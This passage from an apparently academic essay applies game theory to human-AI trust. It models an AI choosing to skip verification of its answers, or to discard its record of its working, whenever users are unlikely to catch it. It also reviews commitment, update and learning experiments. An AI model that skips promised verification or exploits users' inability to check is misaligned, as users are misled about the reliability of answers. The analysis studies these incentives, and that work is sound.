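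The checking game is less fragile. Suppose the mark is always right but looking at it lowers the human's payoff by 0.05. In one equilibrium, the AI skips and the human checks without looking. In another, the AI verifies 95% of the time, and the human looks at the mark half the time and relies without looking the other half. Relying without looking gives her 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and looking gives her 2.85 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 = 2.85. The AI earns 3 by verifying and an average of 3 by skipping, because she catches it half the time. Looking half the time is therefore enough to support verification 95% of the time, provided the players settle on this equilibrium.

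### Why a policy that nobody can revise is different

Bagwell's argument depends on the AI switching from verifying to skipping while the human continues to rely. If the AI cannot switch and the human knows this, the argument does not apply. The human relies whatever the mark shows, and each player gets 3.

A locked AI can even gain from the noise. Suppose the developer locks in a verification rate of 90.5%, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. After a "skipped" mark the human is again indifferent, and under the strong rule for ties she relies. The AI's payoff is then 4 − 0.905, or about 3.10, instead of 2.94. Without the lock, she has to check many of the answers marked "skipped" to deter the AI from skipping more often, but the lock already prevents that. Her payoff is 2.71 in both cases.

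However, the human has to learn about the lock from a source that does not raise Bagwell's problem again. Suppose the developer privately chooses whether to lock the AI into always verifying or always skipping, and the human sees only a report of this choice that is wrong 5% of the time. The developer is then in the AI's earlier position. If the human is certain that the developer chose verification, she disregards a report to the contrary, and the developer does better by choosing to skip. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't answer the objection. A law allowing only systems that cannot skip verification would help, as would letting the human fully inspect the system herself, because she would then not have to guess what the developer chose.

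### Noisy commitment in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin. The leader's payoffs, in German marks, were 1.6 times the AI's payoffs in the checking game. The leader could choose the Stackelberg action, which corresponds to verifying, or the action that was best against any fixed response. The follower then saw a signal and chose between two responses. Unlike the human in the checking game, followers had a reason to resist the leader, because they earned 2.40 marks in the Stackelberg outcome and 4.80 in the equilibrium without commitment.

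Huck and Müller ran three sessions, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The signal of the leader's choice was always correct in one session, wrong 1% of the time in another and wrong 10% of the time in the third. The students played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. Leaders wrote their choices on stickers inside envelopes and drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the signal on the outside would be correct. After choosing, followers opened the envelopes and saw what the leader had done. Huck and Müller later ran another session with 11 pairs and ten rounds, in which the signal was wrong 10% of the time.

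| Signal wrong | Leaders choosing the Stackelberg action, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **1%** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| **10%, five rounds** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **10%, ten rounds** | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction was fairly accurate in the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders gave up the Stackelberg action. With experience, play moved away from the prediction, mainly because followers treated the signal as if it were the action. When the signal indicated the Stackelberg action, followers chose the response that Bagwell's equilibrium requires in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that followers would respond to the signal and took advantage of it. The lack of progress in the session without noise is odd, and Huck and Müller attribute it to boredom with an easy task.

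The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four variants of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Müller concludes in a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, that the signal's quality explains the results, not the mere knowledge that the leader had moved first.

The data fit the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens reasonably well, but this is a weak test. Few followers saw a signal that the leader had chosen the other action, so there is little evidence on how they respond to it. Unlike many users of AI, the followers also knew how often the signal was wrong and learned the truth after every round. A user who never finds out whether the AI verified an answer has much less to learn from.

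### Policies that may not last

A developer may be partly committed, meaning that its stated policy will probably stand. Let ρ be the probability that it does. Otherwise, the developer switches the AI to skipping before the human acts, and she can't tell whether this has happened. If the stated policy is to verify with probability *p*, the AI verifies with overall probability ρ*p*, and the human relies on it if this is at least one third.

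The AI can make up for the doubt by promising more. With ρ = 0.8, it should commit to verifying about 42% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.42 is about one third. It then earns 11/3 on average, the same as with full commitment. The AI can do this whenever ρ is at least one third, though at exactly one third it has to promise to verify everything. Below that, no promise is enough, so the human checks and the AI gains nothing from committing.

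Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego varied ρ directly in an experiment reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019; final version in *Econometrica*, 2022). The computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red one. A receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while a sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a public plan that set the probability of each message for each colour. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the plan. The message followed the public plan with probability ρ and the revised plan otherwise.

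If senders are free to lie, theory predicts that commitment makes them more informative. A fully committed sender does best by calling every red ball and half the blue balls red. A "red" message then has an even chance of being true, which is just enough to persuade the receiver. Without commitment, the sender would call every ball red and the receiver would ignore the message.

If senders can withhold the colour but cannot lie, the prediction reverses, and commitment harms the receiver. An uncommitted sender who sees a red ball reveals it, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue. A committed sender can plan to stay silent about red balls as well, which makes silence more persuasive and leaves the receiver with less information.

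In the experiment, 384 students at New York University played 25 rounds with changing partners. To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything. The table gives the predictions and the results for the last ten rounds.

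| Chance that the plan stands | Sender may lie: predicted | Observed | Sender may only withhold: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| **80%** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| **100%** | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved behaviour in the predicted direction under both rules, but by less than predicted. Receivers' guesses depended strongly on what the plan implied about the message when the plan was certain to stand, but they largely ignored the plan when it had only a 20% chance of standing.

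Senders were less consistent. When the plan had an 80% chance of standing, some senders acted as if they could not commit, in about 30% of strategies in the version with lying and 33% in the version without. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. Aversion to lying cannot explain it, because in the version with lying these senders called the ball red whatever its colour. They could have earned more by publicly planning to be honest some of the time.

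These results suggest that users who know how firm a developer's commitment is could respond sensibly to its firmness. However, the receivers were told the exact value of ρ, and users of AI have no such number. The results also suggest that some developers may not commit even when they can and would benefit from it.

### Updates

An AI that its developer updates every few weeks has a fixed policy between updates. If users reliably learn the new policy each time, the developer becomes a leader again, and in the checking game it can earn the commitment value between updates. If the updates are unannounced, users cannot respond to the new policy. Suppose the human knows that the AI verifies 90% of its answers, and an unannounced update lowers this to 20%. As long as she keeps relying on the AI, her payoff is 0.6 instead of 2.7, while the AI's rises from 3.1 to 3.8. With a version number, she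 would know that something had changed but not whether she should now check.

Updates can hurt users even when the developer means to help them. Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the human and the AI perform worse together, because what the human learned about the AI's errors is no longer accurate.

In a made-up example, half of a user's questions are routine and half are unusual. Relying on an answer gives her a payoff of 3 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and checking it gives her 1. The old version of the AI gets every routine question right but only 30% of the unusual ones, so she has learned to rely on the routine answers and check the others. Either of two updates would raise the AI's overall accuracy from 65% to 70%.

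| | Routine questions right | Unusual questions right | User's payoff with her old habits | After she adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 100% | 30% | 2 | – |
| **Update A** | 60% | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| **Update B** | 100% | 40% | 2 | 2.1 |

Both updates are equally accurate, so a developer that measures only overall accuracy would see no difference. They are also equally good for a user who has adjusted to them. But until she adjusts, she loses 0.6 per question with Update A, because it makes errors where she has learned not to look for them. Update B makes no new errors on routine questions, so her old habits remain safe.

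A small update can have a large effect. Wang proves that, if the follower's payoff is smooth and sharply peaked around a single best response, that response changes at most in proportion to the change in the leader's signal. Wang's proposed controller therefore limits how much it changes the agent's incentives from one turn to the next, and can hold them fixed for several steps. The checking game does not meet these conditions, because the human has only two actions. An update that lowers the verification rate from 34% to 32% changes her best response from relying to checking. If she knows about the update, the AI's payoff falls from 3.66 to 1.68.

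Some of the human's decisions also outlast a single version of the AI. In the earlier adoption example, a developer could persuade the human to adopt a version that verifies two thirds of its answers, then lower the rate in the next update. To persuade a human who foresees this, the developer would have to commit its later versions to that rate as well.

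## An AI that adapts to the human

With enough experience, a human can learn how often a fixed AI verifies its answers. If the AI adapts to her, her own behaviour changes that rate while she is learning it.

Suppose the AI verifies its answer after every round in which the human checks, and skips verification after every round in which she relies. If she checks for a month and finds out what the AI did, she will see that it verified almost every answer, which suggests that she should rely. If she then relies for a month, the AI skips verification on every answer after the first, which suggests that she should check. Treating the AI as fixed misleads her both times. If she knows the rule, she does best to alternate, checking an unverified answer and then relying on the verified one that follows. She then averages 2 per round, compared with 1 if she always checks, and the AI averages 2.5.

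People seem to treat adaptive opponents differently. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment with Stag Hunt, a game in which two players must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. People took significantly longer over their moves against agents that learned from rewards and costs than against agents with set strategies, such as always hunting hares. They may have been trying to guide the learning agents towards stags.

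### Three kinds of adaptation

The word "adaptive" covers three arrangements that have different consequences for commitment.

An AI may re-optimise in every round, choosing the action that best serves its objective given the human's behaviour. Such an AI has no commitment, so in the checking game it always skips and the human checks.

An AI may also learn, moving gradually towards whatever has worked best so far. How quickly it learns compared with the human then matters a great deal. A system that adjusts to each user within a conversation learns quickly, while one that its developer retrains twice a year learns slowly.

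The developer may instead fix and disclose a rule that responds to the human, such as the rule of verifying after checks. Doing so still counts as commitment.

A few rounds of play may not be enough to tell an AI that re-optimises from one committed to a rule, since both change their behaviour after the human does. When following the rule would lower the AI's payoff in the current round, an AI that re-optimises departs from the rule, while a committed AI keeps to it.

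### Committing to a response

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a responsive rule π, which assigns one of the leader's actions to each follower action *y*, instead of a policy *x* that ignores what the follower does. The follower chooses the *y* that maximises her payoff *V*(π(*y*), *y*). The leader anticipates this and chooses the rule that maximises its own payoff *U*(π(*y*), *y*). The leader has to see the follower's action before it acts, or at least be able to react quickly.

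A responsive rule can earn the AI more than a fixed policy. In the game about keeping a record, the best fixed policy the AI could commit to was discarding the record of its working half the time, which gave it 3.5. Suppose it can instead commit to keeping the record if the human relies and discarding it as soon as she starts to check. Checking now gives her 0 and relying gives her 1, so she relies. The AI earns 4, the highest payoff in the game, without ever discarding the record.

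In the checking game, no threat can make checking worse for the human, because she gets 1 by checking, whatever the AI does. Even if the AI sees whether she is about to check, it has to verify a third of the answers she relies on, and its payoff stays at 11/3. A game is incentive-controllable if a responsive rule can get the leader its best outcome overall. Unlike the record game, the checking game isn't incentive-controllable, because the AI's best outcome would give the human less than she can get by checking.

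### Why the slower player leads

When both players learn, their relative speed can decide which of them leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, it leads, and spammers do best to write emails that get past it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. Their results for the week depend mostly on the filter after it has reacted to their emails, so they should choose those emails with that reaction in mind.

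Strategic classification is the study of systems that judge people who can change their data in response, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Most models in the field assume that the system leads. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn and prove that the outcome depends on how often the system updates:

- If the system updates much more slowly than people adapt, it can reach the Stackelberg equilibrium with itself as leader.
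- If it updates much faster, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium with the people as leader.

The faster side has time to reach its best response between the slower side's moves. The slower side is therefore in the position of a leader, choosing each move with the other side's response in mind, even if nobody has announced a commitment. Ride-sharing drivers have used this by switching off their apps together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then switching them back on.

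The result requires that the two sides adapt at different speeds and that the slower side learn how the faster side reacts and take that into account. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people's choices become, on average, as good as the best single choice in hindsight, which is a lot to expect of a scattered population. They also assume that the system can detect how fast people adapt.

In the checking game, a fast AI makes the human the leader, but she gains nothing from this because the AI skips verification no matter what she does. A slow AI can earn much more, almost its commitment value of 11/3, if it holds its verification rate steady long enough for her to learn it.

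But leading is not always better. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, a model predicts an outcome from people's data, and the people want high predictions. In a version with one feature, the feature's true weight is 1, its natural variance is 1, and people can raise it by up to 2.

| | Model leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| **How far people raise the feature** | 2 | 1 |
| **Weight the model gives it** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
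| **Average gain in people's predictions** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Model's loss, apart from unavoidable noise** | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If the model leads, people raise the feature as far as they can, so the model gives it little weight. If people lead, they stop at 1 because they foresee that raising the feature further would make the model give it less weight, and both sides do better than when the model leads. If people could raise the feature by no more than 1, the order would make no difference. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in logistic regression, a common type of classification, neither side does worse when people lead. In some of their simulations, both sides do better.

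### People against an adapting machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested the effect of speed on people. The human chose a number *h* by moving a mouse or touching a screen, and the machine chose a number *m*. Each had a cost to keep as low as possible:

- human's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125;
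- machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

Participants saw only a bar whose height showed their current cost, and were told to make it as small as possible. They could not see the machine's actions.

If *m* stays fixed, the human's best response is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response to a fixed *h* is *m* = *h*. Both hold when *h* = *m* = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. If the machine instantly matches whatever the human does, her cost becomes (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. The table gives the main possible outcomes, with costs calculated from the two functions.

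| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| **Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| **Consistent conjectures** | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| **Machine's optimum** | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| **Human's optimum** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people recruited online. In the first, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly moving *m* a small step in the direction that lowered its own cost. Larger steps made it adapt faster. Each person played 14 rounds of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds in random order. People's typical actions were close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. This shift lowered the human's cost,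 as predicted.

At the slowest setting the machine stayed at its Nash equilibrium action, so that result shows only that people found their best response to a fixed action. The result at the fastest setting is more informative, because people had to discover that the machine was reacting to them. Someone who adjusted *h* as if *m* would stay fixed would end up at the Nash equilibrium at any speed. The participants evidently judged their movements by what happened to the bar after the machine had reacted.

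In the second experiment, the machine used a rule of the form *m* = *Lh* plus a constant, and tried to allow for the human's reactions. It played two rounds with slightly different constants and compared them to estimate how strongly she responded to *m*. It then chose the slope *L* that would be best if she kept responding that way, and repeated the process. It started from *L* = 1, which matches the human. She responds to that rule with a slope of −0.2, so the machine should raise *L* to about 1.17. But the new rule changes her response, so the machine has to estimate it again.

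In theory, this continues until each side's expectation about the other's reactions is correct, which happens at a slope of about 1.35. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. After ten repetitions, the slopes had moved significantly towards the predicted values, but the change in actions was not statistically significant. The shift helped the human and harmed the machine. Allowing for her reactions left the machine worse off because it did not account for how its own rule affected them.

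The third experiment corrected this. The machine again played pairs of rounds, but now with slightly different slopes, and compared its costs at the end of each. It then moved the slope in the direction that had lowered its cost. Over ten repetitions, the typical actions moved from the human-led equilibrium to the machine's optimum, and by the end the machine's cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible.

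The rule that achieves this in theory is *m* = (5/11)*h*. When both actions are 0, a small reduction in *h* would lower the human's cost at a rate of 2/15 if *m* stayed at 0. But the rule also reduces *m* by 5/11 as much, which raises her cost at a rate of 5/11 × 22/75 = 2/15. The two effects cancel, and any larger change in *h* raises her cost. She stays at 0 because it is her best response to the rule, although the rule was chosen entirely for the machine's benefit.

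This is a reverse Stackelberg game, played by trial and error. Within a round, the machine reacted to the human almost at once, so it followed her actions. But it kept its rule fixed for the 20-second round and judged the rule by the results after she had adjusted. The machine was therefore the leader in choosing rules, because it changed its rule more slowly than she adapted to it. It did not need to announce the rule or estimate her cost function.

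The human does worse at the machine's optimum than with a machine that simply follows her, but better than with one that stays fixed at its Nash action. Her cost is 0.096, compared with 0.080 in the human-led equilibrium and a much higher cost in the Nash equilibrium.

The three experiments support the theory for a simple task with immediate feedback. The slopes at the end of the third experiment differed significantly from the predicted 5/11, even though the machine's cost was about as low as predicted. Participants received $2 however well they did, and each experiment lasted about a quarter of an hour at most. A person who had longer to study the machine might learn to influence its choice of rule. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on without end, but they did not observe this. (Chasnov and colleagues published the work in *Scientific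 Reports* in 2025.)

### When more information helps less

A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), confirmed the effect of speed in games where each side controlled two numbers. It also tested whether people do better if they know more about their own costs. Thirty people saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI's action stayed the same.

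Both groups moved from near the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium as the AI became faster. But the group with the grid stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the human. The grid showed the result of each move as if the AI would stay still. When the AI reacts quickly, the human moves to a lighter dot and finds that it has darkened, because the AI has moved too. Isa and colleagues suggest that people trusted the grid more when they found the AI's reactions hard to anticipate. A display for users of an adaptive AI should therefore show results after the AI has reacted, if possible.

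The AI's cost was lowest when it adapted at an intermediate speed, where people's actions were about halfway between the two equilibria. This is probably because the AI's optimum in this game was exactly halfway between the equilibria, not because moderate speed is better in general.

Isa and colleagues reproduced the effect of speed with a simulated human who tries two nearby actions, gives the AI some time to react to each, and moves towards the better one. A slow AI has hardly reacted by the time she compares the results, so she behaves as if it were fixed. A fast AI has finished reacting by then, so she learns to lead.

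### Retraining and the optimum it misses

A developer can update an AI slowly without being a leader, for example by retraining it each time on users' current behaviour as if that behaviour would stay the same. Research on performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict, separates two goals that a developer who retrains this way can confuse.

- A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces.
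- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model's use would produce.

Retraining gives no reason to change a stable model, but a different model might get better results by changing how people behave. *Performative Prediction* (2020), in which Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework, points out that stability and optimality are generally different goals. The optimal model never has a higher loss than a stable one, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes, and neither property implies the other.

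Repeated retraining leads to the stable model if people's behaviour does not change too much in response to changes in the model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the condition as ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result for several players who all retrain.

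In the game of Chasnov and colleagues, retraining leaves both players worse off than they could be. Suppose the machine keeps *m* fixed until the human has settled on her best response, then sets *m* to the best value for that response, and repeats this. Starting from 0, *m* goes to −0.133, −0.178, −0.193 and so on towards −0.2. The condition holds, since ε is 1/3 and γ and β are both 1, and the process converges to the Nash equilibrium, where the machine's cost is 0.020 and the human's is 0.144. If the machine had kept *m* at −0.08, the human would have chosen −0.16, and the costs would have been 0.016 for the machine and 0.108 for the human.

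Retraining misses this outcome because it ignores the machine's influence on the human, which is also missing from the government's calculation in Kydland and Prescott's model. At the better outcome, raising *m* slightly raises *h* by a third as much, and each unit of *h* lowers the machine's cost by 0.24. Raising *m* therefore lowers the cost by 0.08 per unit through its effect on *h*, and retraining leaves this out. If the developer subtracted 0.08*m* from the cost that the machine minimises, retraining would lead to −0.08 by itself. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes a general method of this kind, which adds a term to the retraining objective so that the process can settle on the optimal model.

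In the checking game, an ordinary product test could lead to the same mistake. Suppose an AI verifies half its answers, users rely on it, and it earns 3.5. The developer tries a version that verifies only 20%. If the test ends before users notice, the AI earns 3.8 and the new version looks better. Once users know the new rate, they check, and the AI earns 1.8. A developer that wants to lead has to run its tests long enough for users to adjust. The slow system of Zrnic and colleagues reaches its Stackelberg equilibrium because it gives people time to adjust to each model before comparing it with others.

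### Learning algorithms facing strategic consumers

A learning algorithm's performance can also depend on what people know about its past. *AI in Action* (Waizmann, 2025) studies a firm that uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally experiments, and does so less over time. In every round the firm meets a new consumer, who chooses the best response to what she expects the algorithm to do.

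In Waizmann's main example, a retailer provides high-quality or low-quality customer service, and a consumer with a defective product asks for a repair or returns it. The economy can be in three states. In one, high quality pays the retailer more whatever the consumer does, and in another, low quality does. The remaining state has these payoffs, with the retailer's first:

| | Consumer returns product | Consumer asks for repair |
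|---|---|---|
| **Low quality** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **High quality** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

This game is almost the same as the checking game. Each of the retailer's payoffs is 1 less than the AI's, and the consumer's payoffs are the same as the human's, except that a return with high-quality service gives her 2. She asks for a repair if she thinks high-quality service is more likely than not.

If consumers see the quality before they choose, the algorithm learns to provide high quality. Consumers then respond predictably to each action, so the algorithm learns that high quality gives a payoff of 2 and low quality a payoff of 1. The problems start when consumers see only a signal of the quality, even if the signal is nearly always right.

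Suppose the signal is wrong 5% of the time and the algorithm is transparent, meaning that consumers know the state and see all the algorithm's past actions and payoffs. They can then work out its estimates and predict its next action, unless it experiments. If low quality has the higher estimate and the algorithm tries high quality in only 0.5% of rounds, a signal of high quality is correct less than 9% of the time. Consumers therefore return the product whatever the signal is. When the algorithm tries high quality, it gets 0, which confirms its low estimate for that action. This is Bagwell's objection again, except that here the leader also draws the wrong conclusion from its own experiments. Waizmann proves that a transparent algorithm can get stuck in this way at any strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each player's action is the only best response.

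An opaque algorithm can avoid this trap. Waizmann calls an algorithm opaque if consumers see neither its past nor the current state, although they know how it works. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and consumers know that the algorithm eventually learns to provide high quality in one state and low quality in another, whatever it does in the third. Whether the signal indicates high or low quality, it is then correct at least 90% of the time, so consumers follow it. In the state shown in the table, high quality now earns the retailer 1.9 on average and low quality 1.1, so the algorithm learns to provide high quality.

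Consumers can gain from this too. In that state they get 3 when the retailer provides high quality and they ask for a repair, but only 1 if the algorithm is stuck. Each consumer would still prefer to know more about the algorithm, since that could only improve her own decision. But her informed decision would teach the algorithm not to provide high quality to later consumers. Waizmann shows that if signals are precise enough and what the algorithm learns to do is also best for consumers, they do at least as well on average with an opaque algorithm. If what it learns isn't best for them, they may do worse.

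This argument for opacity is narrow. Consumers still need an accurate signal of what the algorithm has just done, and they have to know that it sometimes has reason to take each action. In the original checking game, skipping is always better for the AI, so hiding its past would not by itself make the signal informative. The consumers also meet the algorithm only once, so none of them can benefit from training it. Even when the algorithm learns to lead, it settles on a single action. In the checking game, that would at best be always verifying, which gives the AI 3, less than the 11/3 it could get from the best random commitment.

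Waizmann also compares the algorithm with a firm that chooses its actions strategically and knows all the payoffs. If consumers see the past, the best equilibrium for a strategic firm is at least as good as anything the algorithm can achieve, because consumers can threaten to punish low quality and the firm, unlike the algorithm, takes the threat into account. If consumers can't see the past, they can't punish the firm, and the algorithm can do at least as well as the firm and sometimes better. The firm would choose low quality whenever that earned more in the current round, whereas the algorithm changes its behaviour only slowly. A firm that hands its decisions to a learning algorithm has therefore committed itself to a way of learning, even though the algorithm's actions keep changing.

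## A human who infers the AI's policy from its past actions

A human who is still learning the AI's fixed policy can only respond to her estimate of it, which is rough at first. The AI's best commitment therefore depends on how much of its past behaviour she has seen.

### Ten observed answers

Suppose the AI in the checking game verifies with a fixed probability *p*, and the human finds out after each round whether it did. After ten rounds she estimates *p* as the share of answers it verified. She relies if the estimate is above one third, so the AI must have verified at least four of the ten. A human who started out thinking every value of *p* equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule would make the same choice after ten rounds. If the AI had verified *k* of the ten answers, she would expect it to verify the next one with probability (*k* + 1)/12, which is above one third only if *k* is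 at least 4.

The AI's expected payoff in the next round is 2 − *p* plus twice the probability that she relies.

| Probability of verifying | Chance that she relies | AI's payoff | AI's payoff if she knew *p* | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44% | 2.55 | 3.67 (strong rule) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 3.16 | 3.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.65 | 97% | 3.30 | 3.35 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

Verifying one answer in three is the best commitment against an informed human, but it is the worst of these four against a human who has seen ten answers. At that rate, more than half of all samples of ten contain three or fewer verified answers, which leads her to check. Against her, the AI's best policy is to verify about 64% of the time. The extra verification lowers its payoff, but it gains more because she rarely sees so few verified answers that she checks. The human also gains, because the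 AI verifies almost twice as often.

This benefit shrinks as she sees more. The next table gives the AI's best policy for different numbers of observed answers.

| Answers observed | AI's best probability of verifying | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 3.30 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 3.53 | 1.35 |
| Policy known | 1/3 | 3.67 | 1.00 |

The human does better under any given policy if she knows it. But a developer who expects her to know it can choose a policy that is worse for her. In this game she would be best off if the developer designed the AI for people who had seen very little of its behavior.

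### The inferability gap

Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study this problem for Stackelberg games in general in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* The leader uses the same random policy in every interaction, and the follower responds each time to how often the leader has taken each action so far. The inferability gap at interaction *k* is the leader's expected payoff against a follower who knows the policy, minus its expected payoff against one who knows only the *k* − 1 earlier actions. In the checking game, the gap after ten observed answers is 1.12 at *p* = 1/3, 0.34 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.05 at *p* = 0.65. It is zero if the AI always verifies.

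For a follower who chooses an exact best response to her estimate, Karabag and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

ν / (*d* √(*k* − 1)),

when the leader's highest and lowest payoffs differ by 1. Here ν measures how random the policy is. It is the square root of the sum of *x*(*a*)(1 − *x*(*a*)) over the leader's actions *a*, where *x*(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. The other quantity, *d*, is the distance from the policy to the nearest policy at which the follower's best response changes. The proof takes three steps:

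1. The follower responds wrongly only if her estimate is on the far side of that boundary, so it must be off by at least *d*.
2. The average squared error of her estimate is ν²/(*k* − 1), because chance deviations tend to cancel as she sees more independent actions.
3. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average. Here it limits the chance of an error as large as *d* to ν/(*d*√(*k* − 1)), and a wrong response lowers the leader's payoff by at most 1.

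In the checking game, the chance of a wrong response after *n* observed answers is therefore at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / (|*p* − 1/3| √*n*). For *p* = 0.65 and ten answers, this bound is 48%, while the true chance is under 3%. The bound is very loose for a policy well away from the threshold, and Karabag and colleagues mention that a sharper inequality would improve it for long interactions. It is useful because it shows that a policy is hard to learn when it is random and close to the point where the human changes her mind. The best commitment against an informed follower often has both properties.

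For policies close to that commitment, learning can be as slow as the square root implies. Karabag and colleagues construct a two-by-two game in which the leader can get almost 0.5 from an informed follower, and prove that any policy within ε of this value has an inferability gap of at least ε until the number of interactions reaches roughly 1/(32ε²). For ε = 0.01, the exact formula gives 254 interactions. Learning is similarly slow in the checking game. An AI that verifies 34% of its answers would earn 3.66 from an informed human. But after observing 1,000 answers, a learning human would still check about a third of the time, and the AI would earn about 3.0, no more than it could have earned from the second round onward by always verifying.

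A policy without randomness has no gap after the first observation, so Karabag and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for randomness from the leader's objective. The penalty is largely unnecessary when the players' interests are nearly the same or nearly opposed. In the first case, the leader can take the single action that leads to the follower's favourite outcome and lose little. In the second, the leader can use its zero-sum equilibrium policy, against which the follower's mistakes mostly help the leader. The difficulty is greatest in games such as the checking game, where the leader wants the follower to understand its policy but also gains from making that policy random.

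An AI can also look random without being random. In an example from Karabag and colleagues, a self-driving car decides whether to stop based on its exact distance from a pedestrian. The pedestrian cannot judge that distance and sees only that the car sometimes stops. Similarly, an AI might verify every answer in some difficult category and no others. A user who could recognise the category would learn the rule quickly, but one who couldn't would have to estimate how often the AI verifies answers.

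### Simulated pedestrians and random games

Karabag and colleagues simulate a game in which the car and the pedestrian choose at the same time. The car gets 2 if it proceeds while the pedestrian waits, −8 if it has to brake suddenly because the pedestrian crosses, and 0 if it stops. The pedestrian prefers to wait if the car stops more than half the time, and to cross otherwise.

Against a pedestrian who knows its policy, the car does best by stopping just over half the time, which earns it about 1. The same policy earns about −1.5 when the pedestrian has seen only one past action. Half the time, the pedestrian has seen the car proceed, concludes that it never stops, and crosses. In simulations of 100 interactions, repeated 10,000 times, the pedestrian almost always took the action that looked better. If such a pedestrian knew the policy, the car's best choice was to stop 53% of the time.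 After 100 interactions, this policy's average payoff was still lower than that of policies that stopped more often.

They also generated 10,000 random games with four actions for each player, in which the players' payoffs were weakly correlated. With the largest penalty for randomness, the leader's policy was deterministic, and its average payoff reached its final level after one interaction. The policy chosen without a penalty had a higher average payoff than the deterministic one only after about 45 interactions. A predictable policy, even if somewhat "suboptimal", could therefore be better for a user who tries an AI a few dozen times and then decides whether to keep it. That conclusion rests on simulated followers who remember every past action and weigh them all equally.

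### How well people detect a fixed random policy

*Do we detect and exploit mixed strategy play by opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2004) tested whether people can learn such policies. At the University of Arizona, 102 students each played 200 rounds of a variant of matching pennies against a computer that chose Left with a fixed probability, which ranged from 19% to 91% across students. The students knew that they would face the same decision maker throughout, but not that it was a computer or that its policy was fixed. The screen always showed the full history of play.

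In this game, the best response changes when the opponent's rate of playing Left crosses two thirds. Most students exploited computers whose rate was more than about 15 percentage points from that threshold, and earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff. Most did not when the rate was closer to the threshold. Over the last 100 rounds, about two thirds of the students clearly played in the direction of their best response. Students varied widely, and some failed to exploit a computer that played Left only about 30% of the time.

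If the same margin applied to the checking game, an AI would have to verify nearly half its answers before most people relied on it consistently, even after 200 rounds with a complete record. The comparison is rough because the experiment used a zero-sum game and the stakes near the threshold were different.

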